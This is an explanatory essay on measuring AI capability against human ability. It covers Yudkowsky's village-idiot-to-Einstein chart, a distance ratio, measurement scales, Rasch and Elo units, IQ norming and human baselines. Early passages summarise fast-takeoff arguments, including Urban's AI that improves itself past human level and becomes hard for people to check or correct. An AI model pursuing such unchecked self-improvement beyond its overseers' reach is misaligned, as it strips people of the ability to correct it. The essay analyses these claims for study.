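# Comparing AI capability with human ability on one scale: is a language model closer to a typical person than a typical person is to the most capable people?

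## The question and the picture it comes from

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with human ability by putting both on a single line, which runs from simple animals through the ordinary adult to somebody like Albert Einstein. Anyone who accepts such a line can compare the gaps on it, and one long-running argument is about whether a language model is closer to a typical person than a typical person is to the most capable people. A language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it can use this training to answer questions, write software or work through a proof.

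People care about the answer mainly because it suggests how long AI will take to get from the ability of an ordinary adult to beyond that of every human being. An AI system at the first level is useful for a good deal of paid work, while one at the second would be far harder to check, correct or compete with. If people differ little on the relevant scale, AI may move between those levels quickly. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an extreme illustration, in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. If the human range is wide, steady progress would leave AI inside it for years or decades, and governments and employers would have that long to adapt. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses the usual names for the two cases, "fast takeoff" and "slow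 takeoff".

### The chart of 2008

The picture behind the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who drew it in lectures and described it in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He begins with the everyday scale of intelligence, which has the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He thinks this scale is parochial because people deal socially only with other people, so they notice only the differences between people. His replacement puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together toward the left, with the last two almost touching. The line continues to the right, past all humans, to imaginary minds from science fiction, such as a computer the size of Jupiter.

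He contrasts this with a scale that a colleague, Carl Shulman, had noticed among academics who talk about transhumanism. Its marks are evenly spaced, running from the mouse and the chimpanzee through the village idiot, the average human and the college professor to the "transhuman", with Einstein last.

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on stories about planet-sized minds, and he admitted that arguing from stories is a fallacy. The rest of his argument is mostly about anatomy. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, that their genetic differences amount to "engine tweaks", and that the "brain-design-distance" between them is much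 smaller than the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee. Readers pointed out at the time that a mouse has those brain structures too, so the list cannot by itself show that the gap between humans is small compared with the gaps below it.

The drawing has no units and doesn't mark a typical person. Its lower human mark is the village idiot, so the short gap between the human marks covers the whole human range, and the distance from an ordinary adult to a genius is only part of that gap.

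The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He grants that the gap between a dumb and a clever person looks large to humans, but holds that on a wider view "the two have nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). In a TED talk the next year, excerpted by CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, he turned the marks into stops on a railway. Researchers work for many years to reach the mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a celebrated living physicist. Bostrom thought the train would probably not stop at "humanville station".

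Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay on the blog Wait But Why, added a mechanism. In a passage that Kottke (2015) highlighted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, an AI system at village-idiot level improves its own intelligence until it reaches Einstein's level, where the work becomes easier and the leaps get bigger. Urban also drew intelligence as a staircase. In an excerpt that another blogger posted in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), a machine two steps above humans does things that people could never comprehend, much as a chimpanzee can never understand that skyscrapers can be built. So by 2015 the chart came with predicted dates and a mechanism, whereas the 2008 post is about brains and gives no dates.

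Later, a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, challenged this picture, claiming that in many fields the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. The writer's examples included mathematics, theoretical physics, programming, fiction, music and games. The writer guessed, from intuition and without measurements, that the gap in chess between Magnus Carlsen and the median human is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a "dumb" one.

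Other contributors found some of the writer's examples circular, such as the claim that a median human could not have invented general relativity before 1920. People think of that feat because almost nobody could have managed it, so it would set Einstein apart however narrow the human range was. Others attributed most of the gap between the median and the best to training. The discussion also switches between "practitioner" and "person". The median chess club member plays far better than the median adult, who may barely know the moves, so a comparison that starts from the club member answers a different question.

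### Three distances under one name

Alexander found the chart convincing when he first saw it. In summarising the case for it, he lists the "objective terms" in which the gap from mouse to chimpanzee is far larger than the gap from the average person to Einstein: the evolutionary work it took, the number of neurons, differences in brain structure, and performance on various tasks. These terms measure three different things. Neuron count and brain structure describe a mind's design. Performance is how well the mind does on a given task. Evolutionary work is the effort or time needed to get from one level to the next, and its counterpart for AI is the labour, computing power and calendar time that engineers use. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, similarly separates performance from development effort. It has no formal unit for effort,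 and no measure of performance that holds across all possible minds.

Things with similar designs can perform very differently. Runners' bodies are nearly identical in design, yet by AI Impacts' figures the fastest runners take half as long as mediocre ones to run 100 metres and a quarter as long to run a mile. The same may be true of brains. Every generation adds new harmful mutations to the human genome, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people carry different numbers of them. If such mutations affect thinking, people will differ noticeably in how well they think, whether a better brain is easy or hard to design. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it work worse, but doesn't show an engineer how to improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has much the same cognitive architecture as a living one but cannot think.

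Alexander suggests another way the same result could arise. In his analogy, a girl has an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of the blocks. It is very slow, even though the computer is very fast. Perhaps human brains, which solve hard problems of motion in milliseconds whenever someone catches a ball, do chess and long multiplication in a similarly indirect way, and the people who excel have found a way to use more of the brain's underlying power. Alexander is not satisfied with this idea himself, because driving ought to suit the brain's natural abilities, yet people vary widely in how well they drive.

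Large differences in design or brain size can also go with small differences in ability. When Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess in 1996 and 1997, the computer examined millions of positions a second, while Kasparov looked at very few and relied on trained judgement. Their designs had almost nothing in common, yet each won one match. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* quotes a critic of Bostrom who argues that animal brains grew greatly in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a leap in power like the one that came with humans. Bostrom expects the gap between a supercomputer and a human to be like the gap between a human and a mouse. The critic asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

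Whether human differences are "tiny in the space of brain designs" also depends on which feature of the brain one measures. All humans look alike in their anatomy, but Alexander notes that brain volume among 46 adult men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's, at 500. Alexander rightly treats brain size as a very weak proxy for intelligence, but it is enough to show that the choice of feature matters.

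The effort needed to get from one level of ability to another doesn't necessarily match the difference in design or in performance. If the village idiot and Einstein are only a few tweaks apart, an engineer who already had a working human brain to modify and knew the tweaks could get from one to the other quickly. AI developers have neither, and chess programs, which never resembled brains, took decades to improve from the level of weak players to that of the champion. (Yudkowsky himself conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated this distance.) A large difference in human performance can also take little effort to cross. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is far better at arithmetic than someone who can multiply two-digit numbers, but a maker of pocket calculators can cross that gap by adding a few digits to the display and the circuit. AI Impacts concludes that the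 spread among humans is very little evidence about the pace of AI, because observers would see a considerable spread however hard intelligence is to improve.

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued against ranking minds by what they accomplish. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum while the other did physics, only the second would leave an impressive record, though their minds were the same. Yudkowsky meant his chart to describe whatever in a mind generates accomplishments. His argument is a fair reply to a scale built from historical achievement, but it has less force against a test that both Einsteins could take on the same afternoon. Such tests are the usual way to compare people with AI systems.

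### Typical person, top human, model

The question is precise only if all three points on the scale are defined. The typical person, T, is the median adult of a stated population on a stated measure. The top human, G, stands for either the best performers in that population at a stated rarity, such as 1 in 1,000, or the best in the world. The model, A, is the AI system being compared. Its description has to include the version, the tools it may use and the test settings, because the same model can score quite differently with web search or more time.

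Three terms come up often in these comparisons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with people. A score's percentile is the percentage of a population that scores below it, so T is at the 50th percentile and a 1-in-1,000 performer is at the 99.9th. A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The makers of IQ tests usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average.

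The distance ratio, R, is the distance from A to T divided by the distance from G to T:

R = |A − T| / |G − T|

Alexander's FAQ has a toy scale with a rat at 10, a chimpanzee at 30, the village idiot at 60, the typical person at 100 and Einstein at 200, though he warns that IQ does not work like this. On this scale, a model at 140 has an R of 0.4. Since that is below 1, the model is closer to the typical person than the typical person is to Einstein. A model at 300 has an R of 2. A model at 60 also has an R of 0.4, so R is of little use unless we also know whether the model is above or below T.

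This question is easy to confuse with whether the model is closer to the typical person than to the genius. At kilometre 170, the model is 70 kilometres from the typical person and only 30 from Einstein, but its R is 0.7, which is still below 1. A model between T and G is nearer to T than to G only if R is below one half.

R depends heavily on which kind of distance is measured. If the distance is in design, R is huge, because T and G have almost the same brain and a language model has no brain at all. It would be huge even if the model could barely add. If the distance is in exam performance, the same model might have an R of 0.4. If the distance is in development time, and the model has passed T but not yet reached G, R is the fraction of the time from T to G that has already passed, which nobody can know until a model reaches G. These values don't contradict one another, and people who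 cite the chart against one another are often defending different ones.

Even when we compare only performance, a value of R for one task may not hold for another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, criticizes what it calls the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale of intelligence. If AI does not fit such a scale, an excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assuming broad ability elsewhere, and a blunder on an easy task does not by itself disprove great general intelligence. Each value of R therefore applies only to the measure that produced it until someone justifies combining them.

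A measure can rank everyone correctly and still leave the size of the gaps in dispute. Alexander considers the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 units against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of three against a factor of five). He says he does not know which way to think about it.

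## Which scales allow distances to be compared

Whether to subtract two measurements or divide them depends on what the numbers mean, and psychologists were arguing about this long before AI. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, and its members debated for seven years without agreeing. To resolve the dispute, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely a user may change the numbers before the scale stops serving its purpose.

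An ordinal scale gives only order. One of Stevens's examples is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank by seeing which mineral scratches which. Any numbers that keep the same order would work equally well as ratings, so the size of the gap between two ratings has no meaning.

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts anywhere on the scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales. If the temperatures on three days are 10, 20 and 40 °C, or 50, 68 and 104 °F, the second rise is twice the first on both scales (20 degrees against 10, or 36 against 18). But the last day is not twice as hot as the middle one, because the zero on each scale is a convention. Ratios are meaningful on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the last day is only about 7% hotter than the middle one. Stevens thought ratio scales were rare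 in psychology, though Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, claim that their levels of AI capability form a ratio scale.

The distance ratio R needs an interval scale, but it doesn't need a true zero. A user of an interval scale may replace every score x by ax + b, where a is positive. The b drops out of each difference and the a cancels:

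R = |(aA + b) − (aT + b)| / |(aG + b) − (aT + b)| = |A − T| / |G − T|

Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms usually changes R. Stevens used such transformations to test scales. If a scale works just as well after its values are squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale. He described measures of intelligence as ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". Psychologists computed averages from them anyway, and he did not want to forbid this because the results were often useful.

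### What order alone can settle

Two people may disagree about the right scale for an ability but agree about who is better than whom. Either can then convert the other's scores into their own with an increasing function f, which keeps everyone in the same order. Switching scales this way can change whether R is above 1, depending on where the model ranks.

If the model is between the typical person and the top human, then T < A < G, and f(T) < f(A) < f(G) for every scale f that keeps the order. The distance from T to A is then only part of the distance from T to G, so R is below 1 on all of these scales.

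If the model is at least as capable as the top human, the distance from T to A is at least as large as the distance from T to G, so R is at least 1 on every such scale.

If the model is below the typical person, the two distances lie on opposite sides of T and do not overlap. Multiplying every distance below T by a positive number k, while leaving those above T unchanged, keeps the ranking the same but makes R k times as large. The choice of k can therefore make R greater or less than 1.

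Much of the argument about how to construct the scale is therefore unnecessary. If a model scores above the median adult but below the best people on some measure, R is below 1 whether or not the scale has equal units. This conclusion is fairly weak, since it holds equally for a model that has only just passed T and for one about to overtake G. It also depends on a test that can distinguish all three. If the model and the top human both answer every question correctly, they tie and R is 1, though a harder test might put either of them well ahead.

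Even for a model below T, it helps to ask how unequal the units would have to be to change the answer. If R is 0.2, a point below T would have to be worth more than five times as much, on average, as a point above it. If R is 0.9, it would only have to be worth about 11% more. Knowing roughly how unequal the units could be gives us more information than the order of the scores, but less than an interval scale would. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval*, a philosophical paper, argues that the usual division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse to guide measurement well, and that seems to be true here.

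### An example in which the answer flips

If the typical person answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly, the top human 95% and a weak model 20%, then the model is 40 percentage points below the typical person, who is 35 points below the top human. R, the ratio of the first distance to the second, is 1.14, so the model is farther from the typical person than the top human is.

The same results can also be expressed as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The typical person's odds are 1.5, the top human's are 19 and the model's are 0.25. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is called the logit, and the three logits are 0.41, 2.94 and −1.39. On the logit scale, the typical person is 1.79 from the model and 2.54 from the top human, so R is 0.71 and the typical person is closer to the model.

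The answer changes because logits stretch the two ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 85% to 95% multiplies them by more than 3. Both calculations are correct for some purpose. For an employer who pays per correct answer, every percentage point is worth the same, so the 40-point gap is larger. Percentages are less convincing as a measure of ability, since it may take a much better thinker to cut errors from 15% to 5% than from 50% to 40%.

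If the model scores 80%, it is between T and G, so R is below 1 on both scales (0.57 on percentages and 0.39 on logits). But which of the two it is nearer to depends on the scale. The model is nearer to the top human on percentages (0.15 away, versus 0.20 from the typical person) but nearer to the typical person on logits (0.98 away, versus 1.56 from the top human). Two people using different scales can therefore agree that R is below 1 and still disagree about whether the model is nearly a genius or not far above average.

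### The Rasch model and chess ratings

Psychometricians, the people who study how tests measure, have a reason to like logits. Many of them use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty on one scale. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

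Here p is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The odds of a correct answer are even when ability equals difficulty, and each further unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7. When we subtract one person's logit from another's on the same question, b cancels and only the difference in ability remains. A one-unit gap between two people therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on an easy question as on a hard one.

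Chess players use the same model in different units. The Elo system, in its usual modern form, predicts the score s of a player with rating x against an opponent with rating y, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half:

s = 1 / (1 + 10^((y − x)/400))

Rearranging this gives

ln(s / (1 − s)) = (ln 10 / 400) × (x − y)

On the Elo scale, the opponent's rating replaces the question's difficulty, and the unit is smaller. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one logit is about 174 points. In the example with the weak model, the distances of 1.79 and 2.54 logits become 311 and 441 Elo points, and R is still 0.71 because the conversion multiplies every distance by the same number.

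The example depends on an unstated assumption that all the questions are equally hard. In that case, the logit of a person's expected percentage is their Rasch ability θ minus the questions' shared difficulty b, which drops out of R. On most tests, the questions differ in difficulty, so the expected percentage is an average over several curves, and its logit no longer differs from θ by the same constant for everyone.

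Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3. People with abilities of 0, 3 and 6 are evenly spaced, and they can expect to score 50%, 75% and 98%. In logits, the first two scores are about 1.1 apart and the last two about 2.6 apart. Distances in the middle of the scale shrink because people there get most of the easy questions right and are unlikely to get the hard ones right.

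This is enough to reverse the result again. If the typical person, the top human and the weak model score 60%, 95% and 20% on this mixed test, their Rasch abilities are 1.67, 5.20 and −3.41. The typical person is then 5.08 from the model and 3.53 from the top human, so R is 1.44. Even people who agree to use logits therefore can't work out R from the three percentages without knowing how hard the questions were. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, makes the general point about schools that the number of right answers is not an interval scale of achievement unless the questions are equal.

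Comparing people and AI on one scale also requires the gaps in difficulty between questions to be the same for models as for people. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested something similar by comparing how people and nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech. It used an extended Rasch model, with added terms for each rater's strictness and the steps of the rating scale. The milder survey items, such as those about respect and insult, had similar spacing on the human and model scales. The items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much farther apart on the models' scale, and two items changed position in the order. Yet the two scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This is only indirect evidence about ability, because rating comments is different from taking a test, but it shows that order can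 carry over from people to models even when distances don't.

### How IQ scores get their bell curve

IQ scores look as though they have equal units. To make them, a test publisher typically gives the test to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores and converts each rank into a percentile. The publisher then looks up where that percentile falls on a bell curve, the normal distribution, and computes

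IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a bell curve has that percentage of people below it. The 84th percentile becomes 115, the 97.7th becomes 130, and somebody who is 1 in 1,000 gets 146.

IQ scores form a bell curve because the test's publisher converts the raw results to fit one. The same conversion could turn incomes into "income quotients" with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 115 to 130 would then represent far more money than the step from 100 to 115, even though both are 15 points. Equal differences in IQ could likewise correspond to unequal differences in ability.

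One argument for the bell curve is that ability is the sum of many small influences, as height roughly is, and such sums tend to be bell-shaped. If ability does follow a bell curve, stretching the ranks to fit one restores equal units. But IQ scores can't confirm that it does, because they would be bell-shaped even if ability were not. Ballou counts percentile ranks among the scores without equal units, along with "normal curve equivalents", which use the same method as IQ with different constants. Stevens seems to have been unsure whether standard scores have equal units. His 1959 classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and puts standard scores under interval scales with a question mark.

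Switching from IQ points to percentiles can change whether a model is nearer to the typical person or to a top human. A model with an IQ of 115 is 15 points above the typical person, and a 1-in-1,000 top human is 46 points above, so R is 0.32 and the model is nearer to the typical person. In percentiles the distances are 34 and 49.9, so R is 0.68 and the model is nearer to the top human. Nobody can be more than 50 percentile points from the median, so with this top human R can never be above 1.002, whatever the model's score. Researchers who give IQ tests to language models must use one of these two scales or go back to the raw answers.

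### Do Rasch units measure ability?

The Rasch model avoids the bell curve but assumes that a logistic curve relates ability to the chance of success. Birnbaum's 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* explains how much of this is convention. If several groups of people have rising success rates on one question, a psychometrician may assign them any rising numbers as their abilities, which amounts to choosing the shape of that question's curve. The curves for all the other questions then depend on the data. The data could therefore contradict the Rasch model's claim that, on a single scale, every question has a curve of the same shape, placed farther to the right for harder questions.

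Even when the claim is true, the scale can be written in more than one way. The chapter also gives a form of the Rasch model that replaces θ and b with their exponentials, which makes distances differences in odds rather than log-odds but predicts exactly the same answers. An older model uses the cumulative normal curve, and with suitable units its probabilities never differ from the logistic ones by as much as 0.01. For the test with equally hard questions, these choices give the following results.

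| Scale | T | G | Weak model (20%) | R | Stronger model (80%) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Normal-curve units | 0.25 | 1.64 | −0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Logits | 0.41 | 2.94 | −1.39 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| Odds | 1.5 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.14 |

Logits and odds are equally good at predicting who will answer what, yet for the weak model their values of R differ by a factor of ten. Physical quantities can have the same problem. A cube with sides of 2 cm is halfway between cubes of 1 cm and 3 cm by side length, but much nearer to the small one by volume (1, 8 and 27 cubic centimetres). Neither measure is the true size of a cube, and the choice between them depends on whether we want to line the cubes up or fill them with water.

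Real tests often don't fit the Rasch model exactly. Birnbaum's chapter reports that the questions on five language tests, taken by 3,805 people, differ far more than chance would explain in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones, so their curves have different slopes. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found in six sets of data that harder questions tended to have steeper curves, and showed that transforming the ability scale could remove this pattern. The transformation stretches the upper part of the scale relative to the lower part. That lengthens the distance from T to G more than the distance from T to a weak model, and so lowers R.

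Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has a more basic objection. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, he argued that psychometricians had never seriously tested whether mental abilities are quantities. An ability might have an order but no amounts, in which case there would be no distances to measure. *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004) applies this to IRT, where each answer can be treated as the result of a person's ability plus random error. Without the error, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability was at least as great as the question's difficulty, so the test would give only a ranking. Michell writes that psychometricians "derive what they want most (measures) from what they know least", because everything the model adds about the size of gaps comes from the assumed shape of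 the error.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that error is unavoidable and a realistic model has to include it. Hardly any psychological test satisfies the error-free version, in which everyone who gets a hard question right also gets all the easier ones right. They add that researchers regularly test IRT models against data and reject the ones that fit badly. They admit that this never tests the assumption of quantity by itself, but say that scientists always test several hypotheses together. Michell answers that when a model fails, psychometricians blame everything except this assumption, and that none of six textbooks he examined mentions it as a possible cause. He also points out that a good fit proves little, since questions based on Piaget's stages of child development, which have an order but no amounts, have fitted the Rasch model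 too.

Double cancellation, a condition from the theory of conjoint measurement, tests for quantity using only comparisons of success rates, without assuming any particular curve. Suppose Ben does at least as well on question 1 as Ann does on question 2, and Carla does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 3. If success depends on ability minus difficulty, we can add the two inequalities. Ben's ability and the difficulty of question 2 cancel, so Carla must do at least as well on question 1 as Ann does on question 3. When Carla is more able than Ann but question 1 is harder than question 3, the order of the people and questions alone doesn't guarantee this result, so a failure would count against the assumption of quantity.

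Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard the Rasch model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error, because its curves are parallel. Michell accepts that the model predicts the cancellation conditions but complains that psychometricians don't check them. Domingue (2014) explains in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* that errors in people's answers make the conditions hard to verify. He uses a statistical method that estimates the success rates while forcing them into the order the conditions require.

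Michell is right that a well-fitting Rasch model doesn't prove that ability comes in equal units. But when the model fits, a difference in logits still measures how much the odds of success change, and Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, argue that most physical measurement relies only on this kind of additivity in practice. An R in logits is therefore a reasonable answer to a question about odds of success, but weaker evidence about how much more intelligence one test taker has than another.

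The errors may also be worst at low abilities, where they matter most. Domingue's earlier dissertation, also called *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (2012), found that applying the Rasch model to certain data that don't fit it squeezes the low estimates together. This would make a language model below the typical person look too close to T, and make R too small. The distortions were small in his simulations, but those dealt with schools and educational programmes and didn't try to place a machine far below the students.

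## Fixing the typical person and the most capable people

Even on a scale with equal units, R depends on who counts as "typical" and who counts as "most capable". A typical person could be the world's median adult, a crowdworker (someone who does small online tasks for pay), a university graduate or a working professional. The most capable people could be the top 1 in 1,000, the leaders of a field or the best person alive. Claims that an AI system has reached "human level" often define neither group.

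Chess shows how much the choice matters, because players already agree on the Elo scale. AI Impacts puts beginners at around 800 and the world champion at around 2,800, and its record of chess programs starts at about 1,300. If the champion is G and a program rated 1,300 is A, R depends on T as follows, where the ratings for the club player and the professional are only illustrative.

| Choice of T | Rating of T | Distance from A to T | Distance from G to T | R |
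|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 500 (A is above T) | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| Club player | 1,600 | 300 (A is below T) | 1,200 | 0.25 |
| Professional | 2,400 | 1,100 (A is below T) | 400 | 2.75 |

The program plays equally well in all three rows. R is the same whether T is the beginner or the club player, although the program would score about 95% against the beginner and 15% against the club player. When T is the professional, the program is almost three times as far from T as the champion is.

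The right row depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether software can read X-rays should compare it with working radiologists, since nobody else would do the job. The chart with the village idiot and Einstein is about people in general, so the first row probably fits it best.

### Who is in the human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test that models also take. In AI research, this group is often whoever was easy to recruit, and Romero and colleagues mention graduate students, the researchers' own collaborators and crowdworkers. Psychologists have a similar problem, since many of their studies rely on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Graduate students probably do better than the median adult on almost any academic test, so a model that beats the median adult but not the students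 will look below average if the students serve as T.

Even a carefully drawn sample can come from the wrong population. PISA and TIMSS, two large international surveys of schoolchildren, use proper sampling, but a pupil's chance of solving a geometry problem may be very different from an adult's. Many adults have forgotten their geometry or had little schooling, and some have declined with age or illness, while others use geometry at work every day. Romero and colleagues require a language model to adjust for all of these, among other things, when it estimates the whole world's success rate from a sample.

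On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, experts in the relevant fields average about 70%. Romero and colleagues cite scores of 85 to 88% for the best models at the time. We can't calculate R from these two figures alone, because the average expert is neither the median adult nor G. The best experts must score higher than their group's average.

Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation in 2025. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, the review found pervasive faults, including small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no reporting of uncertainty. Any of these can change R. If the people got easier questions than the model, T and G will both look too high compared with the model's score. If 25 people took the test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average is uncertain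 by about 6 points either way, so a model that scores 5 points above that average may still be below the average of the population they came from.

Developers can make such faults visible by describing the baseline properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for this. Developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also give the human results, the test conditions and any important differences from the test the model took. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025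 with the whole standard and found noticeable differences between the criteria and what the developers did.

The same checklist requires a reason for summarising the human results with any statistic other than the mean or the one used for the model. But T is a median, which can be far from the mean. If nine people solve one problem each and a tenth person solves 41, the mean is 5 and the median is 1. A model that solves three problems is then above the typical person but below the "human average".

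### Why the top is hard to measure

The scale of an IQ test is based on the results of a group of people called the standardisation sample. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, Alfred Binet's 1908 revision of his intelligence test for children used a sample of only 200 children, and using a standardisation sample then became normal practice. A sample of 200 people cannot directly rank anyone as rarer than 1 in 200, which is an IQ of 139 on the usual modern scale.

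Larger samples don't move this limit much. With 2,450 people, the highest scorer is 1 in 2,450, or about 3.35 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 150. To give anyone a higher score, the publisher has to extend the bell curve past everyone who took the test. If the curve held that far, the best of 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of 195. A sample of 2,450 cannot confirm this, because it would look nearly the same if the real tail were much longer or shorter.

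Even the best score in the sample depends partly on chance. A random group of 2,450 people contains, on average, one person in the top 1 in 2,450 of the whole population, but about 37% of such groups contain nobody that capable. The chance that a group this size contains nobody in the top 1 in 1,000 is 9%. For a human baseline of 30 people, that chance is 97%, so the best score in a small baseline is usually a poor substitute for G.

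The choice of G can change the answer. If G is a 1-in-1,000 human, a model with an IQ of 150 is slightly farther from the typical person than G is, with an R of 1.08. If G is the best of 8 billion people, with an IQ of 195, R falls to 0.53. We also have to state the IQ scale. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a medical review that had to combine several tests, gives a standard deviation of 15 for the Wechsler tests but 16 for the Stanford-Binet. If scores follow a bell curve, an IQ of 150 is about 1 in 2,300 on the 15-point scale and 1 in 1,100 on the 16-point one.

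A rarity such as "one in a thousand" is also ambiguous unless the population is stated. Suppose one adult in 1,000 is a mathematician, and these are the adults who are best at mathematics. The top 1 in 1,000 mathematicians are then one in a million among adults. In IQ-style units, the cutoff for that group is about 25 points above the cutoff for the top 1 in 1,000 adults.

Many tests also have a ceiling, a highest possible score that several people reach. If five of the 2,450 people answer everything correctly, they tie at about 1 in 490, and nobody who takes the test can directly get an IQ above about 143. Harder questions would separate these five people but would make the test less useful for everyone else. AI Impacts mentions a sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero while somebody scored 100. The median adult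 would almost certainly have scored zero too, as would many people who are much better at mathematics. To measure the whole distance from T to G, a tester therefore needs questions with a wide range of difficulty, or several tests that share enough questions to link them.

Chess ratings avoid the ceiling because a player who always wins can look for stronger opponents. They link beginners to the champion through long chains of games and don't require a standardisation sample. Few other abilities have ratings like these.

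### Talent and practice

The world chess champion is the best of those who took up the game seriously, and someone with more talent may never have learned to play. AI Impacts points out that most figures for the spread in skill within a profession leave out people who never entered it. It adds that nobody knows how much of the spread comes from general mental ability and how much from learning or qualities such as persistence.

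The distance from T to G can therefore be measured using either what people can do now or what they could do after the same training. In the table of chess ratings, a beginner might move from the first row to the second by joining a club and playing for some years. Schooling has raised the abilities of whole populations in a similar way. When few people could read, the median adult would have scored zero on a written exam, and little of the improvement since then comes from changes in human brains.

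Employers usually care about what people can do now. Someone who claims that human minds are nearly alike needs to compare people who have had equal practice, perhaps by measuring how quickly they learn a task that is new to all of them. A language model is hard to include fairly in such a comparison. It has learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so no amount of human practice is clearly equivalent to its training.

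### From twofold to fiftyfold

David Wechsler, the psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York for whom the Wechsler IQ tests are named, tried to measure the human range directly. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he ranked people from lowest to highest and, for every 1,000, divided the 999th person's measurement by the 2nd person's. He left out the lowest and highest person so that outliers wouldn't distort the ratio. He did not want to use standard deviations because very little of his data followed a bell curve.

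Wechsler went through about ninety major studies, each of between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. The psychologist William Stephenson gave some of the ratios in a review of *The Range of Human Capacities*: 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning task. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than most of us believe. He also thought the ratios clustered around powers of 1.26, but Stephenson suspected that this pattern came from an unconscious search for perfection.

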